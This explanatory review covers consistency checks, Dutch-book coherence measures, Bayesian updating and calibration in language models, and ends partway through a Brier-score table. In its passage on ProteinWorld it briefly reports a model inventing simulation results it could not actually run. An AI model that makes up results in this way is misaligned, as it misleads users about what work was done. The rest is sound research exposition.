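A single contradiction shows that a model is inconsistent, but passing a thousand checks does not prove that it is consistent, because it may fail the next one. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they used a search algorithm to look for troublesome chess positions as when they drew positions at random.

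### Families of questions

Most checks use one of a few logical relations. A model fails if its answers break the condition in the last column.

| Check | Questions | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is a whale a fish? Is it false that a whale is a fish? | Exactly one yes |
| Entailment | Does Ann own a brown dog? Does Ann own a dog? | If yes to the brown dog, then yes to the dog |
| Transitivity | Was Curie born before Einstein? Was Einstein born before Turing? Was Curie born before Turing? | If yes to the first two, then yes to the last |
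| Mutual exclusion | Is Paris in France? Is Paris in Germany? | No more than one yes |
| Equivalent rewording | If it's raining, the ground is wet. It's raining. Is the ground wet? / If the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining. It's raining. Is the ground wet? | The same answer to both |

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, combined several of these checks. They wrote 350 families of questions, each with an original and four rewordings, and counted a family as consistent only if the model got all five versions right. This is a demanding standard. If a model gets each version right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in only

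0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77% of families. A score of 77% could therefore come from a model that makes occasional mistakes and has no particular trouble with rewording. If the errors cluster in the same families, the score will be higher.

GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right. If the rewordings had been equally easy, it should have passed about 95% of the families, but it passed 60.3%. The model got both the original and the reworded question right 98.7% of the time when the rewording used the passive voice, but only 72.4% of the time when it replaced the "if" sentence with its contrapositive, as in the example about rain. Using the contrapositive changes the required inference from modus ponens to modus tollens, so the reworded question may simply be harder.

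The family score adds little to these separate rates. Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's rates for the four most common rewordings gives 57%, close to its actual score, although not every family contains all four. The score also depends on an answer key, so a model that got all five versions wrong would count as inconsistent even if its answers were consistent with one another.

The larger GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families. Asking it to think step by step left that figure unchanged, and the same prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 points. Setting GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to high, so that it reasoned at length before answering, also left the total at 86.6%, because large gains and losses cancelled out.

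| Type of question | GPT-5.4, no reasoning (%) | GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92 | 20 |
| All families | 86.6 | 86.6 |

One of the nested negations is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The correct answer is yes, because the two negations cancel. But some of the failures without reasoning may come from reading the question conversationally instead of literally, as with Hasan and colleagues' "Is it not correct...?" questions. The jump to 94% with reasoning shows that GPT-5.4 can usually follow the literal reading.

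GPT-5.4's failures on quantifiers are harder to excuse. With high reasoning effort, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and was wrong every time. Gu and Chen's breakdown by type of rewording implies that it gave this answer throughout at most five of the 40 failed families. In the others, it gave a definite answer to one wording and "Cannot be determined" to another. OpenAI's older reasoning model o4-mini passed 96.9% of all the families, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this problem.

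### Avoiding contradiction by not answering

A model can avoid contradictions by refusing to commit itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, asked small open models whether a conclusion φ follows from some premises and, separately, whether its negation ¬φ does. If p(φ) and p(¬φ) are the probabilities that the model gives to answering yes, their measure of contradiction is

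max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1).

The contradiction rate is zero for any model that always answers no. Qwen2.5-3B averaged only 0.025, but it committed to an answer on just 7.4% of the 204 problems. TinyLlama committed to an answer on 79.4% and contradicted itself to some degree on every problem, because it leaned towards yes whatever the question. Neither model is useful for logical reasoning. Both are tiny by current standards, but the flaw in the measure would affect larger models too. A contradiction rate is informative only alongside the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer.

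Larger models can also answer "unknown" too often. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested models on 204 problems from the same source, FOLIO, written in logical notation. The models had to label each conclusion true, false or unknown without a chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "unknown" for 72.6% of the conclusions that the premises proved or disproved, and GPT-5.2 did so for 41.5%. The negation check misses this error if the model also answers "unknown" to the conclusion's negation, because the two answers are consistent.

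Huang and colleagues used such pairs to improve models' answers. Their program prompts the model with the conclusion and its negation. If the model gives one firm answer and one "unknown", the program prompts it to reconsider the "unknown" and, if that doesn't help, infers the missing label from the firm answer. If both stay unknown, it uses a narrower prompt about whether each statement follows. If the two firm answers conflict, it prompts the model to choose between them. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Sonnet 4.5. The method also increased the number of undecidable conclusions that Sonnet labelled true or false, from 13 to 21. The program needed between four and five calls to the model per problem on average, and the study didn't compare this with using the same number of calls to repeat the original question.

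*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, an earlier repair method that works with a larger network of answers. REFLEX collects a model's answers to related questions, records which answers support or conflict with each other, and resolves the inconsistencies. Any such method can make answers consistent by keeping the wrong one, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

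### Negated questions and irrelevant sentences

Models also mishandle negation when the answer is a name instead of yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any other city would correctly answer the negated question, but models often said Madrid both times. On questions they had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. The rates for the eight models ranged from 37% to 71%.

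Taken literally, the two answers mean that Madrid both is and is not the capital of Spain. But hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a listener might assume that the "not" was a slip. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that doesn't rule out such a charitable reading.

Their experiments inside the open models suggest another explanation. The word "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capitals. If the original answer has strong support, the weakening isn't enough to displace it, which fits the finding that models repeated their most confident answers most often. The team then trained models to shift further from an answer the more confident they were in it. This reduced the failures and harmed the models' general abilities less than ordinary retraining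 did.

Another kind of test adds an irrelevant sentence without changing the question itself. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) added "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The study compared 30 answers to the original question with 30 answers to versions containing such additions, for 16 models and six benchmarks. A question got a low stability score if the answers shifted.

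The team tested whether stable answers are more often right by measuring the chance that a correct answer has a higher stability score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The result was 0.917 for simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 for short factual questions, but only 0.597 for school statistics. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring agreement gave 0.861, 0.792 and 0.577. Adding irrelevant sentences therefore detects errors somewhat better than repetition alone, but on the statistics questions a stable answer is hardly more trustworthy than an unstable one. Unlike a contradiction between two answers, which proves that one of them is false, stability is only statistical evidence about truth.

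### Do the rules apply to language models?

Someone who contradicts themselves seems irrational, but it's less clear that this criticism makes sense for a language model. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the irrational from the *arational*. An irrational person falls short of standards of rationality that apply to them, whereas no such standards apply to something arational, such as a toaster.

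Hofweber and colleagues argue that models trained only to continue text are arational about consistency, meaning that they have no duty to be consistent. These models are trained to predict what people write, and people often contradict one another, so a model that predicts well would reproduce the contradictions. Beliefs, by contrast, aim at truth, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true because the world contains no contradictions. On this view, further training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's internal states the same aim, and with it a duty to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues also raise an objection to their own view, which is that people can reward only the answers they *believe* to be true.

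Their distinction helps to explain an odd result in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models that had only learned to continue text. One check was that a model that accepts "dog" as a continuation of "A Golden Retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". Google's smallest Gemma 3 model satisfied checks of this type better than chance on 79.7% of items. The largest one tested, which has over 40 times as many parameters, did so on 45.2%. Larger models increasingly favoured the specific word over the general one. That is probably a good prediction, because people rarely describe a Golden Retriever as a mammal. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

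### The preface paradox

Philosophers disagree about whether even a rational person's beliefs have to be consistent. Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes an author who writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain some mistakes. The paradox comes from four claims that all seem plausible.

1. The author has good reasons for every statement in the book, s₁ to sₙ, and rationally believes each one.
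2. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author rationally believes that at least one of s₁ to sₙ is false.
3. The statements in the book and the statement in the preface can't all be true.
4. It is never rational to hold beliefs that one knows can't all be true.

The arithmetic is the same as for families of questions. If a book contains 300 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author should therefore be confident in each statement and also confident that the book contains at least one mistake.

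Makinson's tentative reply was that each belief can be rational even if the whole set isn't. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author has to change some belief to have a rational set, and it's hard to see which one. Dropping a statement from the book means giving up something very likely to be true, while dropping the preface means claiming the book has no errors. Nearly half a century later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposed criteria for when to keep them.

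A weaker preface, such as "I could be wrong about any of this", would avoid the inconsistency because it is compatible with every statement in the book being true. The inconsistency arises only if the preface flatly asserts that something in the book is false.

### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, reaches an outright contradiction. Imagine a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner.

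1. It is rational to accept any claim that is probable enough, say at least 99%.
2. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 99.9%, so it is rational to accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket.
3. If it is rational to accept each of several claims, it is rational to accept them all joined by "and".
4. So it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose.
5. But it is also rational to accept that one ticket will win.

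One reply is to reject the third step, the rule for joining claims with "and", because each ticket is almost certain to lose but the probability that they all lose is zero. But *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* points out that without such rules, conclusions can depend too much on how someone phrases a problem. A person might accept two claims written as separate sentences and reject the single sentence that joins them. Makinson's later paper keeps a weaker "lossy" version of the rule, in which the joint claim can have less support than its parts.

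John Pollock instead rejected the second step. We have equally good reason to believe that each ticket will lose, but these beliefs can't all be true, so on his principle of *collective defeat* none of them is justified. This seems too strict, because anyone who buys a ticket should live on the assumption that it won't win. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that the principle would also leave the book's author with no justified belief in any of its statements.

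Pollock treated the two cases differently. In the lottery, each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win, so if 998 tickets have lost, each of the remaining two has a 50% chance. Finding that 298 statements in a book are true gives no such reason to doubt the other two. If anything, it suggests that the author is careful.

Another option is to give up the first step and have only credences, without also deciding which claims to accept. For each ticket, a credence of 99.9% that it will lose is consistent with certainty that one ticket will win. This removes the paradox, but a model taking a yes-or-no test must still turn its credences into answers.

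### Which inconsistencies to count as errors

The paradoxes excuse fewer contradictions than they might seem to. Suppose a reasoner accepts only claims with a probability of at least *t*. Each accepted claim then has at most a 1 − *t* chance of being false. If *n* accepted claims can't all be true, at least one is certain to be false, so these chances must add up to at least 1. This means that

*n* ≥ 1 / (1 − *t*).

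With a threshold of 95%, an inconsistency is excusable only if it involves at least 20 claims, and with a threshold of 99%, at least 100. A direct contradiction involves only two claims, so it isn't excusable at any threshold above 50%. The inconsistency among the three answers about "must" and "might" that GPT-4 models couldn't reconcile would be excusable only at a threshold of two thirds or lower. The checks in the table of question types involve only two or three answers each, so a confident reasoner has no excuse for failing them, provided the questions are clear.

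A model can contradict itself because it lacks knowledge, not necessarily because its logic is bad. If it can't tell whether Curie was older than Einstein but has to say yes or no, its guesses will sometimes conflict, and one of them will still be wrong. Testers can separate these causes by allowing "I don't know" as an answer and counting how often the model uses it.

Long texts need to be tested for consistency differently. Suppose a model writes a report containing 300 factual claims and adds that some of them are probably wrong. A program that searched for any inconsistency could penalize the report, although the model has been as sensible as the author in Makinson's preface paradox. But if the report gave one date for a treaty on page 2 and another on page 9, that would be a clear error, because those two claims contradict each other regardless of the other 298.

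## Coherence of stated probabilities

Models often answer with a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose one person asks a model how likely it is to rain on Saturday, and another asks how likely it is that Saturday will stay dry. If the model answers 60% and 50%, its answers are inconsistent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

A set of credences is *coherent* if it fits at least one probability distribution. Every probability distribution obeys three axioms. P(A) stands for the probability of A.

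| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | P(A) ≥ 0 | No claim has a probability below zero. |
| Normalisation | P(T) = 1 if T is a logical truth | A claim that must be true has a probability of 1. |
| Additivity | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B can't both be true | The probabilities of claims that exclude each other add up. |

Other familiar rules follow from these. The probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, because exactly one of them must happen. The probability that Mary and Sue both come can't be higher than the probability that Sue comes.

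### Bets that lose whatever happens

The best-known defence of the axioms uses betting. Suppose that someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain considers 60 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If she also has a credence of 0.5 in no rain, she will pay $1.10 in total for that ticket and one that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each priced at the reasoner's own credences, that is guaranteed to lose her money. Hájek reports in *Dutch Book Arguments* that there is little agreement about the origin of the name.

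Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that credences in a finite collection of claims are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever holds those credences. If the credences violate a probability axiom, a bookie can use the violation to choose the bets. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and someone prices a ticket on "A or B" above the combined price of separate tickets on A and B. The bookie sells her the joint ticket and buys the separate ones from her. The payouts cancel, and the bookie keeps the difference in price. If she prices the joint ticket too low, the bookie reverses the trades.

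If the credences do fit some probability distribution, each ticket costs exactly its average payout under that distribution, so every combination of tickets has an average profit of zero. A set of bets that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative average profit, so no such set exists. Hájek points out that people often leave out this half of the argument for coherence, although the argument needs it. If coherent people were also open to sure losses, avoiding those losses would be no reason to become coherent.

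### Finding the best set of bets

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to forecasts of share prices. They showed models a company's last 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. They measured returns in standard deviations, written *z*. One model gave these probabilities:

- *z* from −1 to 0: 0.4000
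- *z* from 0 to 1: 0.3833
- *z* from −1 to 1: 0.8167

The two narrow ranges don't overlap and together make up the wide one, so by additivity the wide range's probability should have been 0.7833. A bettor can exploit the gap of 0.0334 by buying tickets on the narrow ranges from the model and selling the model a ticket on the wide range. The table gives the bettor's profit when each ticket pays one unit, then when each pays a third of a unit.

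| Where *z* falls | Bought: −1 to 0 | Bought: 0 to 1 | Sold: −1 to 1 | Total | Total for thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | 0.0334 | 0.0111 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 | 0.0111 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 | 0.0111 |
| 1 or above | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | 0.0334 | 0.0111 |

Using thirds keeps the total stake at one unit. Without a limit of this kind, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet, and nobody could compare one model's score with another's. Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

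ℓ = max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

In this formula, *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a sale. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The inner part gives the bettor's worst-case profit for a given set of stakes, and the outer part maximizes that profit over all possible stakes.

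A computer can find those stakes with a *linear program*, a method for maximising a quantity under constraints that contain only sums and fixed multiples. The program maximises the guaranteed profit, *t*, while keeping the profit in every outcome at or above *t* and the total stake at or below 1. The stake limit contains absolute values, which aren't linear, but splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold removes them. If the largest possible *t* is zero, the probabilities are coherent.

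The same number can also be read without reference to money, as the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. In the example, raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.0111 closes the gap, and smaller changes would not.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

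Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. They divided returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events after excluding the impossible and certain ones, and asked each question in a separate session. With all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, at 0.199. On a typical stock-day, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. Rounding can't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's 0.002, because the models gave their answers to four decimal places. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the spread may come from differences in how long the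 models reasoned.

Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The models' Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, presumably because nobody can predict the next day's share prices very well. The coherence and accuracy rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence was the better way to tell models apart on this task, since 101 of the 105 possible pairs differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. The coherence test needs no answer key, so Andrews and Sarkar could also run it on returns two, five and ten years ahead.

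GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding 16 questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the bettor's guaranteed profit by 0.0024. That result alone is weak evidence, because the bettor can ignore extra questions, so adding them can never lower the profit. The team therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly they were connected. The guaranteed profit was higher for the tightly connected sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for two days.

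Changes to the prompt had larger effects, again for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Adds how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Prescribes a forecasting procedure based on those counts | Much higher |
| Names the company | Slightly higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline | Much higher |
| Asks about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
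| Asks about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Adds a remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" | Higher |

Some remarks raised incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from two remarks, one in which the user felt optimistic about the stock and one in which the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". A model might reasonably take optimism as weak evidence, and it could still have answered coherently, because all 14 questions carried the same remark. The 70% may have pulled every answer towards 0.7, including the answers about opposite events, which would then add up to more than 1.

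Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The near-zero score when the model was asked all 14 questions together suggests that it can apply the axioms when it can see the related questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern with 30 sets of questions about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would reach a certain rating. They tested three models on three rules: equivalent events get equal probabilities, the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, and a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one. When asked the questions in separate conversations, the models broke almost every rule in more than half of the sets. When asked them in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

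### Does a Dutch book reveal a mistake?

The dispute over de Finetti's theorem is about what follows from it, not the mathematics. In Hájek's version, the argument for coherence assumes that a person's credences match her betting prices, that a Dutch book at those prices exposes her to a sure loss, and that exposure to a sure loss is irrational. It also assumes that the bookie is free to combine bets.

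Betting prices can reflect more than credences. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may pay more for a chance of winning it than their credence justifies. The usual reply is to replace the money with *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person. Hájek answers that the standard way of defining utility already assumes rational preferences, and that coherent credences follow from those assumptions without any bets. The objection matters less for tests of models, because Andrews and Sarkar's score is also a distance from coherence, which doesn't depend on what anyone would pay.

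The assumption about combining bets is called the *package principle*. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states that if someone ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both. The bus passenger is again a counterexample, because two prizes of half the fare are worth little separately and a lot together. Bets can also affect each other. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour, he becomes less confident about her mood. A defender could set such cases aside, but the argument would then not apply to someone who is incoherent only in those cases. The principle is also rather close to the additivity axiom it supports, so anyone who doubts that credences should add up may also doubt that prices should.

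Infinite packages cause worse problems. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but if she eats infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Each piece is worth taking, even though taking all of them is a disaster. A test with 14 hypothetical bets of one unit or less avoids all these problems.

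If the Dutch book argument is really about money, it is harder to infer that people are irrational because their probabilities expose them to a sure loss. People can refuse to bet, and most never meet a cunning bookie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also describes Hájek's "Czech Book" objection that reversing the bets would give the incoherent person a sure gain. Hájek answers it by letting people accept any bet that is fair or better than fair. A coherent person can then also take a sure gain when offered a generous price, but only an incoherent person will accept a sure loss.

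Losing money is a practical failing, but the Dutch book argument is supposed to be about belief. Hájek borrows an example from David Christensen. If a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the probability axioms, obeying the axioms would be prudent, but that wouldn't show that incoherent beliefs are bad *as beliefs*. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) also rejects arguments that judge credences by the choices they lead to.

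The most convincing reply treats the lost money as a symptom of inconsistency. Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay started this line of argument, and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. In the stock example, the model priced the two narrow tickets at 0.7833 together and the wide ticket at 0.8167, although they pay the same in every outcome. Valuing the same thing in two ways is a mistake even if nobody bets. It also matters in practice, because the forecast a user gets depends on how they ask.

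Some incoherence is excusable, because normalisation requires certainty about every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. A person who can't tell whether a difficult mathematical claim is true has good reason for a credence near 0.5, even though that credence exposes her to a sure loss. This excuse doesn't apply to the questions about stocks, since it takes very little mathematics to see that two of the ranges combine to form another.

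### Changing probabilities when evidence arrives

The axioms govern credences at one time. The standard rule for changing them is *conditionalisation*, also called Bayesian updating: after learning E, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(E | H) × P_old(H) / P_old(E).

In a game of 20 Questions, suppose the hidden animal is equally likely to be a shark, a duck or an eagle. The player thinks the chance of a yes to "Does it swim?" is 100% for a shark, 90% for a duck and 10% for an eagle. If the answer is yes, she multiplies each animal's starting probability by its chance of a yes, then divides each product by the sum of all three. This gives 50% for the shark, 45% for the duck and 5% for the eagle.

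A person can be coherent at every moment even if she doesn't update to match her earlier conditional credences. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* recounts that Ian Hacking pointed this out in 1967. An ordinary Dutch book can't guarantee her a loss, but a bookie who trades with her at two different times can. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives an example that can be put in terms of the weather. In the morning, a forecaster has a credence of 0.2 that noon will be cloudy and a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tonight if noon is cloudy. But if she sees clouds at noon, she will raise her credence in rain to 0.6.

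1. In the morning, she pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if noon is cloudy.
2. Also in the morning, she sells a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tonight for 50 cents. The sale is off if noon is clear.
3. If noon is cloudy, she buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tonight for 60 cents.

If noon is clear, she loses the 2 cents. If it is cloudy, she makes 8 cents on the cloud ticket but loses 10 by selling rain at 50 cents and buying it back at 60, so she is again down 2 cents. The bookie needs to know in advance how she will react to clouds. J. Dmitri Gallow writes in an abstract on PhilArchive that the theorems behind such arguments also rest on substantial assumptions about what evidence a person might receive.

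Filbry and colleagues tested updating in two settings. One was 20 Questions with 40 target animals. No official figures exist for how likely each answer is for each animal, so they used the model's own estimates and checked whether its updates followed from them. The other setting, ProteinWorld, has an exact answer. Each game gives the model eight invented classes of protein, six experiments, and the probabilities that connect them. The team compared the model's distribution *q* with the correct distribution *p* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

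KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(H) log [*p*(H) / *q*(H)],

which is zero when the two agree and large when the model has nearly ruled out a hypothesis that the evidence leaves open.

None of the five models updated accurately without reasoning. Their errors led them to choose worse experiments, and in both settings their final probability for the true answer was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian player's. Reasoning made a large difference for the three models that supported it. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player on the simpler version of ProteinWorld and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes.

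A harder version needs numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, and sometimes made up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player. ProteinWorld supplies every probability the calculation needs, so these results show how well a model applies Bayes' rule, but not how well it judges how strongly a real experiment supports a real hypothesis.

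### Training for coherence

The idea of training models towards coherence predates today's chatbots. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations that work like "before" and "after". Fifteen simulated authors wrote each model's training texts, and each author ordered the names consistently but disagreed with the others about the order. Betz and Richardson inferred a model's credence that *a* comes before *b* from the probability it gave to "before" when filling the gap between the two names.

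The trained models were incoherent. For example, reversing the order of two premises changed their credences. Some also failed more than 15% of the checks on transitivity, but coherent credences can fail these checks too. A model failed a check if its credence in "*a* before *c*" was lower than the product of its credences in "*a* before *b*" and "*b* before *c*". Suppose three equally credible authors order the names *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Two put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and only one puts *a* before *c*. The credences are then 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which fail the check because 1/3 is less than 4/9. But they fit the probability distribution that gives each ordering a third, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their condition isn't a law of probability.

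Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own inferences. In each of 300 rounds, a model started from sentences it gave a high probability, wrote texts that continued them, and trained on the results together with some of the original material. This made the models more coherent. Next, Betz and Richardson introduced a fact that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts accepted it and adjusted related credences roughly as conditionalisation requires, while models that trained on the fact alone became badly incoherent. Betz and Richardson call the successful models "noisy Bayesian agents" at most, which seems right because the models' language can express only order.

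In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a more direct method: penalising a model during training by the profit a bettor could guarantee from its incoherent probabilities. Trainers can generate related questions automatically and compute the penalty without knowing any of the answers. Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour, since even an extreme dogmatist can be coherent.

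Suppose a forecaster is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. She gives a probability of 1 to every event that includes this outcome and 0 to every other event, which satisfies all three axioms. No Dutch book can be made against her, because a Dutch book must lose her money in every outcome, and her bets would all break even if her prediction came true. But coherence doesn't prevent her from losing heavily, and she could do so in every outcome that might really happen. Conditionalisation wouldn't correct her forecast either, since a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever evidence she updates on.

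Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, ran into this problem when he tried such a penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small and now-old model. Guaranteed profit on pairs of opposite claims fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four training runs went wrong. Some credences settled at 0.5 for everything, and others became extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. The penalty covered only pairs of claims, such as a claim and its opposite, and answering 0.5 to both satisfies it. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events would expose the constant 0.5 answers, because four separate ranges at 0.5 each add up to 2, but they would not expose the extreme credences, which are consistent with each other.

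Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts largely solved the problem. Eight of ten new runs did not collapse, and the models answered 84.8% of unseen factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty. The larger Qwen2.5-7B did less well, and one of its four runs collapsed.

Dragonevskiy also proposes a reason that models give inconsistent probabilities across prompts. Suppose that 70% of the Russian texts in a model's training data affirm a claim, but only 30% of the English texts do. The best predictor of those texts will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in Russian and 0.3 in English, so a bettor can profit by buying a bet on the claim at the English price and selling it at the Russian price. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because training a model to predict text doesn't involve comparing its answers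 in the two languages.

He found a warning sign in the original 7B model too, before any of this training. It looked almost perfectly coherent on questions within a single format, but it was nearly certain about almost everything, even though many questions were about invented people and objects. SmolLM3-3B, a small model from a different family, was noticeably more confident about real things than invented ones.

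## Calibration and epistemic humility

The forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by 150% had coherent credences, but they bore no relation to how shares behave. *Calibration* is the standard that compares confidence with results. A forecaster is calibrated if the claims she makes at 70% are true 70% of the time, the claims she makes at 90% are true 90% of the time, and so on for every level of confidence she uses:

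P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Besides an answer key, checking this takes many answers, because a single answer given at 70% is just right or wrong.

Testers seldom have enough answers at exactly 70%, so they group answers into bins, such as 65% to 70%. In each bin *i*, they compare the average confidence, confᵢ, with the share of correct answers, accᵢ. *Calibration error* is the typical gap between the two, weighted by how many of the *N* answers fall in each bin (*n*ᵢ). Some testers average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE). Others square the gaps, average them and take the root, which gives large gaps more weight (RMSCE):

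ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) |accᵢ − confᵢ|

RMSCE = √[ Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) (accᵢ − confᵢ)² ]

### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose Nora and Omar answer the same 100 questions and each get 60 right. Nora says she is 60% confident every time. Omar says he is 90% confident on fifty questions, of which he gets 45 right, and 30% confident on the other fifty, of which he gets 15 right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only Omar's confidence helps us decide which answers to rely on.

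The Brier score, which Andrews and Sarkar used for forecasts of share prices, reflects this difference. If *p*ⱼ is the stated probability and *o*ⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

Brier = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)².

Lower scores are better. Nora's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Omar scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on his confident half and 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 on his doubtful half, for an average of 0.15.

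When every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence, the Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. In the table, acc without a subscript is the accuracy over all 100 questions.

| Part of the score | Formula | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) (accᵢ − confᵢ)² | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) (accᵢ − acc)² | 0 | 0.09 |
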